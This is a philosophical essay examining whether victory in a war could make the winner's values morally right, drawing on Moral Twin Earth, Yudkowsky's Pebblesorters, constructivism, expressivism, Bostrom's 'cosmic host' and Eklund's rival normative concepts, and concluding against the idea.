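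A war could produce either of two such communities on the same planet, depending on who won. If A won and raised later generations on its values, their word "right" might come to refer to high output; if B won, it might come to refer to the prevention of suffering. "A's factories are right" would be true in the language spoken after A's victory and false in the language spoken after B's. As with the longer metre, only the word's meaning would have changed, and in both histories the factories would lack what we now call rightness.

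*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) explains why the thought experiment is a problem for naturalists. If it succeeds, their theories of meaning imply that moral facts can differ between two worlds even when the relevant natural facts are the same. Naturalists can avoid this conclusion by keeping the meaning of "right" fixed when they compare the worlds, but they still have to explain why we would seem to disagree with the people A had raised.

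According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), some critics of the argument tell realists to accept that the two communities do not disagree, even though they seem to. Elliott and Isserow argue, more attractively, that disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and doesn't require their words to have the same meaning. If people on the other planet used "right" only for exercise that raised their heart rate, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness. But A's people would use "right" to decide how to treat suffering workers, and we would want to stop them, so the conflict would be real whatever the word refers to.

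One version of naturalism might give the victor more power over what counts as right. Frank Jackson suggests that the meaning of moral words may depend on "mature folk morality", which is ordinary moral thinking after people have tidied and systematized it. If "mature" meant only "whatever people end up believing", A could change what our word "right" refers to by controlling those beliefs. Jackson's followers can avoid this by counting only what people would believe after free and careful criticism, which excludes indoctrination.

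#### Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky imagines a species, the Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps and think a heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, such as seven. He calls what they pursue "p-right". Humans and Pebblesorters who understood each other could agree that a heap of seven is p-right and that saving a child is right. They would not disagree about any facts, but they would act on different considerations.

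In Yudkowsky's view, "right" as humans use it refers to what we care about when we make moral judgements, such as happiness and fairness, and not to whatever the speaker happens to value. If the Pebblesorters conquered Earth and taught every child to love heaps of seven, those children might use the word "right" for what is p-right, or correct by the Pebblesorters' standard. But sorting pebbles would be no more right than before in our sense of the word.

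Critics reply that Yudkowsky has made humans better than Pebblesorters by definition, since "better" is our word. A Pebblesorter could say just as accurately that humans are p-worse. This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks that human morality has authority over every possible mind. But winning a war wouldn't strengthen the Pebblesorters' case, because they could make the same reply before the war or after losing it.

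### Relativism and the loser's standard

Relativists think a moral statement is incomplete until someone specifies a standard, just as "the church is on the left" is incomplete until someone says where they are standing. Whoever wins, the factories are acceptable by A's standard and wrong by B's, because a standard can permit or forbid something even if nobody follows it any more. In this sense Roman law still permits slavery, although no court has applied it for centuries.

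Some relativists say that a moral claim is true if it fits the standard the speaker's society accepts. If A won and converted everyone, later speakers who called the factories good would be right. But their statements would be true because of the conversion, which a popular preacher could have brought about without a war. A victor that failed to persuade people would not make such statements true, and victors can fail at this. By 1947, for example, the Allies had not persuaded most Germans that National Socialism had been a bad idea. Even if A did later convert everyone, our condemnation of its factories today would be true, because our own society's standard applies to what we say.

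The winner might claim that its standard now binds the losers. A relativist can reply that some standards include a rule to obey winners and others don't. The winner would have to give up relativism to say that this rule holds for everyone.

### Who counts in a constructed morality

Constructivists base morality on what agents would agree to under suitable conditions, and ideal-observer theorists base it on what someone fully informed and impartial would approve of. These theories can give a victor more influence over what counts as right than relativism does, because a victor can change which agents exist.

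Before the war, 60 agents exist. After careful reflection, 20 of them would accept A's factories and 40 would reject them. Whichever side wins deletes everyone on the other side and builds 100 new agents that share its view. The share of agents who would accept the factories then depends on who counts:

| Whose views count | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive after the war | 100% | 0% |
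| Everyone who has ever lived | 75% | 12.5% |
| Everyone alive before the war | 33% | 33% |

If a majority decides, the winner can make its values right in the first two rows but not in the third. Including the dead prevents this only if the winner can't outnumber them. If the theory required everyone who had ever lived to agree, A could not make its factories right as long as even one dead opponent would still have rejected them.

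Most constructivists have reasons to reject this kind of vote. An agreement made at gunpoint usually doesn't count, and neither should one that the winner gets by killing everyone who would refuse. Agents that A has built to agree with it are a harder case, since every mind gets some of its values from its makers or its upbringing. Constructivists could instead ask what every possible rational agent would have to accept. The answer would then be the same in both histories, because killing an agent doesn't remove it from the set of possible agents.

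They could also follow John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. People who didn't know whether they would win or lose would have good reason to reject a principle that left the losers with no protection.

In a more personal version, what is right for each agent depends on what that agent would value after long reflection. Carlsmith worries that this puts no limits on where reflection can lead. If someone's thinking drifted towards making as many bricks as possible and stayed there, making bricks would become right for that person. He prefers to treat ethics as a very general way of deciding what to do. Even the personal version would not favour the winner, because although A's victory may prevent B from finishing its reflection, it doesn't change what B would have concluded.

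### Judging a war from outside it

Expressivists hold that moral statements voice attitudes. Critics sometimes conclude that expressivism makes something good if and only if the speaker approves of it. If that were true, a winner could make anything good by altering everyone's minds.

Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, is convinced by Simon Blackburn and Mark Schroeder's reply that "something is good if and only if I approve of it" is itself a moral claim, which expressivists don't have to accept. Someone who opposes cruelty can also oppose it in a history where A has won and altered her brain so that she approves of it. When she says "winning would not make it right", she expresses her present opposition to cruelty in that history.

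A person could also approve of whatever the winner of a war wanted. Expressivists can't refute that attitude merely by explaining what moral language does, but they can oppose it like any other attitude. R. M. Hare, whose theory Eklund considers close to expressivism, held that people who make a moral judgement must apply it to all similar cases. By that rule, if A says its factories are acceptable because it won, it must also say B would have been right to close them if B had won.

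Error theorists deny that there are any moral facts, so they hold that "A's values are right" and "B's values are right" are false in both histories. Error theory doesn't give the winner moral permission to do as it likes, because "you are morally entitled to do this" is also false if it is a claim about moral facts. A victorious error theorist could still run the factories but couldn't truthfully claim a moral right to do so.

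### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft manuscript, Bostrom (2024) comes closer to the claim by suggesting that the wishes of powerful beings could help determine what is right. He uses "cosmic host" for the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include alien civilisations that control whole galaxies, superintelligences, beings who run our world as a simulation, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because an infinite or extremely large universe would contain many advanced civilisations.

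The members of the host might have norms, as countries do. They could develop these norms through contact with one another, or without contact if each could predict the others' choices and adjust its own to match. Or they might have similar values because advanced societies tend to develop in similar ways.

Bostrom thinks we could have self-interested reasons to respect cosmic norms, since the host might treat us better if we did. He also describes three possible moral reasons. The first is that moral truths might consist in truths about cosmic norms, or about an idealised version of them. The second is ordinary courtesy. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The third is that, if moral truth is independent of what anyone wants, the host may know far more about it than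 we do.

The last two reasons don't support the idea that might makes right. The train passenger has a duty not to use superior strength. The members of the host might be experts, who can tell us what is true without making it true. Only the suggestion that morality consists in cosmic norms lets anyone's preferences determine what is right.

Under that suggestion, an agent could still gain some influence over what is right by winning a war, if the host gave more votes to more powerful members. Bostrom lists this among several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per civilisation and votes in proportion to energy, but he doesn't say which is correct. He also allows that a superintelligence built by humans might one day become part of the host.

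If the host contained 1,000 other civilisations with a galaxy each, and votes were proportional to territory, a winner from Earth that settled one galaxy would have one vote in 1,001. Whether A or B won would then matter only if the vote was very close. The winner would have all the votes only if nobody else existed anywhere. It would then be the whole host, and its preferences might determine what was right simply because it had won. Bostrom's proposal is closest to the claim in that case, but he thinks it more likely that others exist.

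Bostrom also recommends that newcomers be humble, and he warns against insisting that our own norms prevail at any cost. The host may care more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about the AI's goals, and an agent that had just exterminated its only rival would seem uncooperative.

The host's members might have become dominant by conquering others long ago. If morality consisted in their actual norms, those conquests would have helped to make the norms right, and Rousseau's objection to the right of the strongest would apply. Bostrom's advice about humility doesn't remove this weakness in the proposal. Idealising the norms might correct for it, but only if the conquered had a say in the idealised version.

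### Choosing between rival moral concepts

On another approach, the victor may be making no factual mistake. *Choosing Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2017) starts from the idea that the concepts we use to value and prescribe are products of history, and that we could have had others. Some of ours may have survived only because certain people won certain wars.

Suppose B's people share our concept "ought" and A's people use a different one, which philosophers write as "ought*". A's people use "ought*" as we use "ought", to decide what to do and to criticise one another, but it applies to different actions. If B's people say that A ought not to run the factories and A's people say that it ought* to run them, both statements can be true. If B's people then say there are good reasons to follow "ought", A's people can reply that there are good reasons* to follow "ought*", and they can answer every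 further criticism in the same way.

In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review with the same title as Eklund's book, McPherson uses a character called Bad Guy to explain the problem. Bad Guy has bad motives and does bad things, but he fully satisfies his own community's normative concepts. Those concepts do the same job for him that ours do for us, whereas if they were only the rules of a horrible game, we could criticise him for playing it. He therefore seems able to return every criticism, which McPherson calls an "alarming symmetry".

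Eklund distinguishes two kinds of realist. A "mere realist" thinks there are objective facts about what people ought to do, and can accept that there are also objective facts about what they ought* to do. An "ardent realist" also thinks that reality itself favours some actions over others. This requires one set of concepts to have a special status, but it is hard to say what that status is. If "special" means "the concepts we ought to use", A's people can answer that they ought* to use theirs. If it means some descriptive feature, people could learn which concepts have that feature and still not know which to live by.

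Victory can't give the winner's concepts the special status either, because it is a descriptive fact that they belong to the winner. A might propose that this fact makes its concepts special, while B might propose that the best concepts belong to whichever side killed fewer people. A could also say that everyone ought* to adopt the winner's concepts, and B could reply that nobody ought to, so they would be having the same argument as before the war.

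Ardent realists can try to avoid this problem by arguing that any two concepts with the same role in guiding action must apply to the same actions. One of the two communities would then be mistaken, though winning wouldn't show which one. Eklund finds it mysterious how a concept's role could determine what it applies to. Even if it did, much the same problem would arise between communities whose concepts had slightly different roles.

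McPherson argues in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018) that ardent realists can answer Eklund's challenge without this escape. He also complains that Eklund's book spends only one paragraph rejecting the idea that our concepts refer to specially normative properties and A's don't. The symmetry is therefore still in dispute. Eklund is inclined to think that, once we know what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, there may be no further fact about which to follow.

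Shamik Dasgupta, in a paper on the metaethics of AI, holds that rival ethical concepts are on a par and that we have to choose between them. If he is right, the winner of a war would gain a lot. It would not be making a factual error merely by using its own concepts, and it could choose which concepts to give everyone it later created or educated.

If the rival concepts were on a par before the war, they remain on a par after it. The losers' concepts were as good as the winner's in every way the theory recognises, so the winner can't say that the losers chose wrongly. Someone who learned of A's victory could still choose B's concepts and condemn the factories without making a mistake. Eklund mentions a view on which the remaining question of what to do calls for a decision, not a belief about a fact. A's victory might prevent anyone from acting on a decision to oppose the factories, but it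 wouldn't make the decision mistaken.

### The problem of timing

If victory settles which values are right, neither side's values are right during the war. This makes it hard to explain why anyone would fight for moral reasons.

Suppose A wants only to do what is right and believes that victory decides what that is. Whether A or B wins, the winner's values become right and the winner puts them into practice. What is right gets done either way, so A has no reason to prefer its own victory. A even has a reason to surrender at once, because a war that destroyed, say, a tenth of everything the winner could use would leave the winner able to do less of what is right.

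A defender of the claim could say that a surrender doesn't count because nobody has won a battle. Two agents that wanted to do right could then fight the smallest battle that would count, perhaps with one robot on each side. If a battle that small doesn't count, the defender has to explain why values become right only after a certain amount of destruction.

A couldn't have a duty to fight so that something will be right at last, because nothing would be right before the war ended, including fighting. If an earlier victor's values still applied, they might forbid both sides to fight. And if the war ended in a permanent stalemate, nobody's values would ever become right, and torture would never be wrong.

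The defender might reply that the eventual winner's values were right all along. The question the two sides were fighting over would then already have an answer, though nobody could know it yet. If A had a 60% chance of winning, it would have to give its own values a 60% chance of being right, and it could raise that figure by building more weapons. It would also have to wait until the end of the war to find out whether it had been wrong to torture its prisoners. A would still have no moral reason to prefer its own victory, since whichever side won would turn out to have been right.

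Real combatants would need other reasons to fight. A paperclip maximiser fights because it wants paperclips, whether or not making them is right. B fights because it thinks the workers' suffering is already bad and would still be bad if A won. An agent like B can't accept that winning makes the winner's values right without giving up its reason for fighting. The paperclip maximiser could accept this, but if it lost to an agent that hated paperclips, it would have to admit that making them had become wrong.
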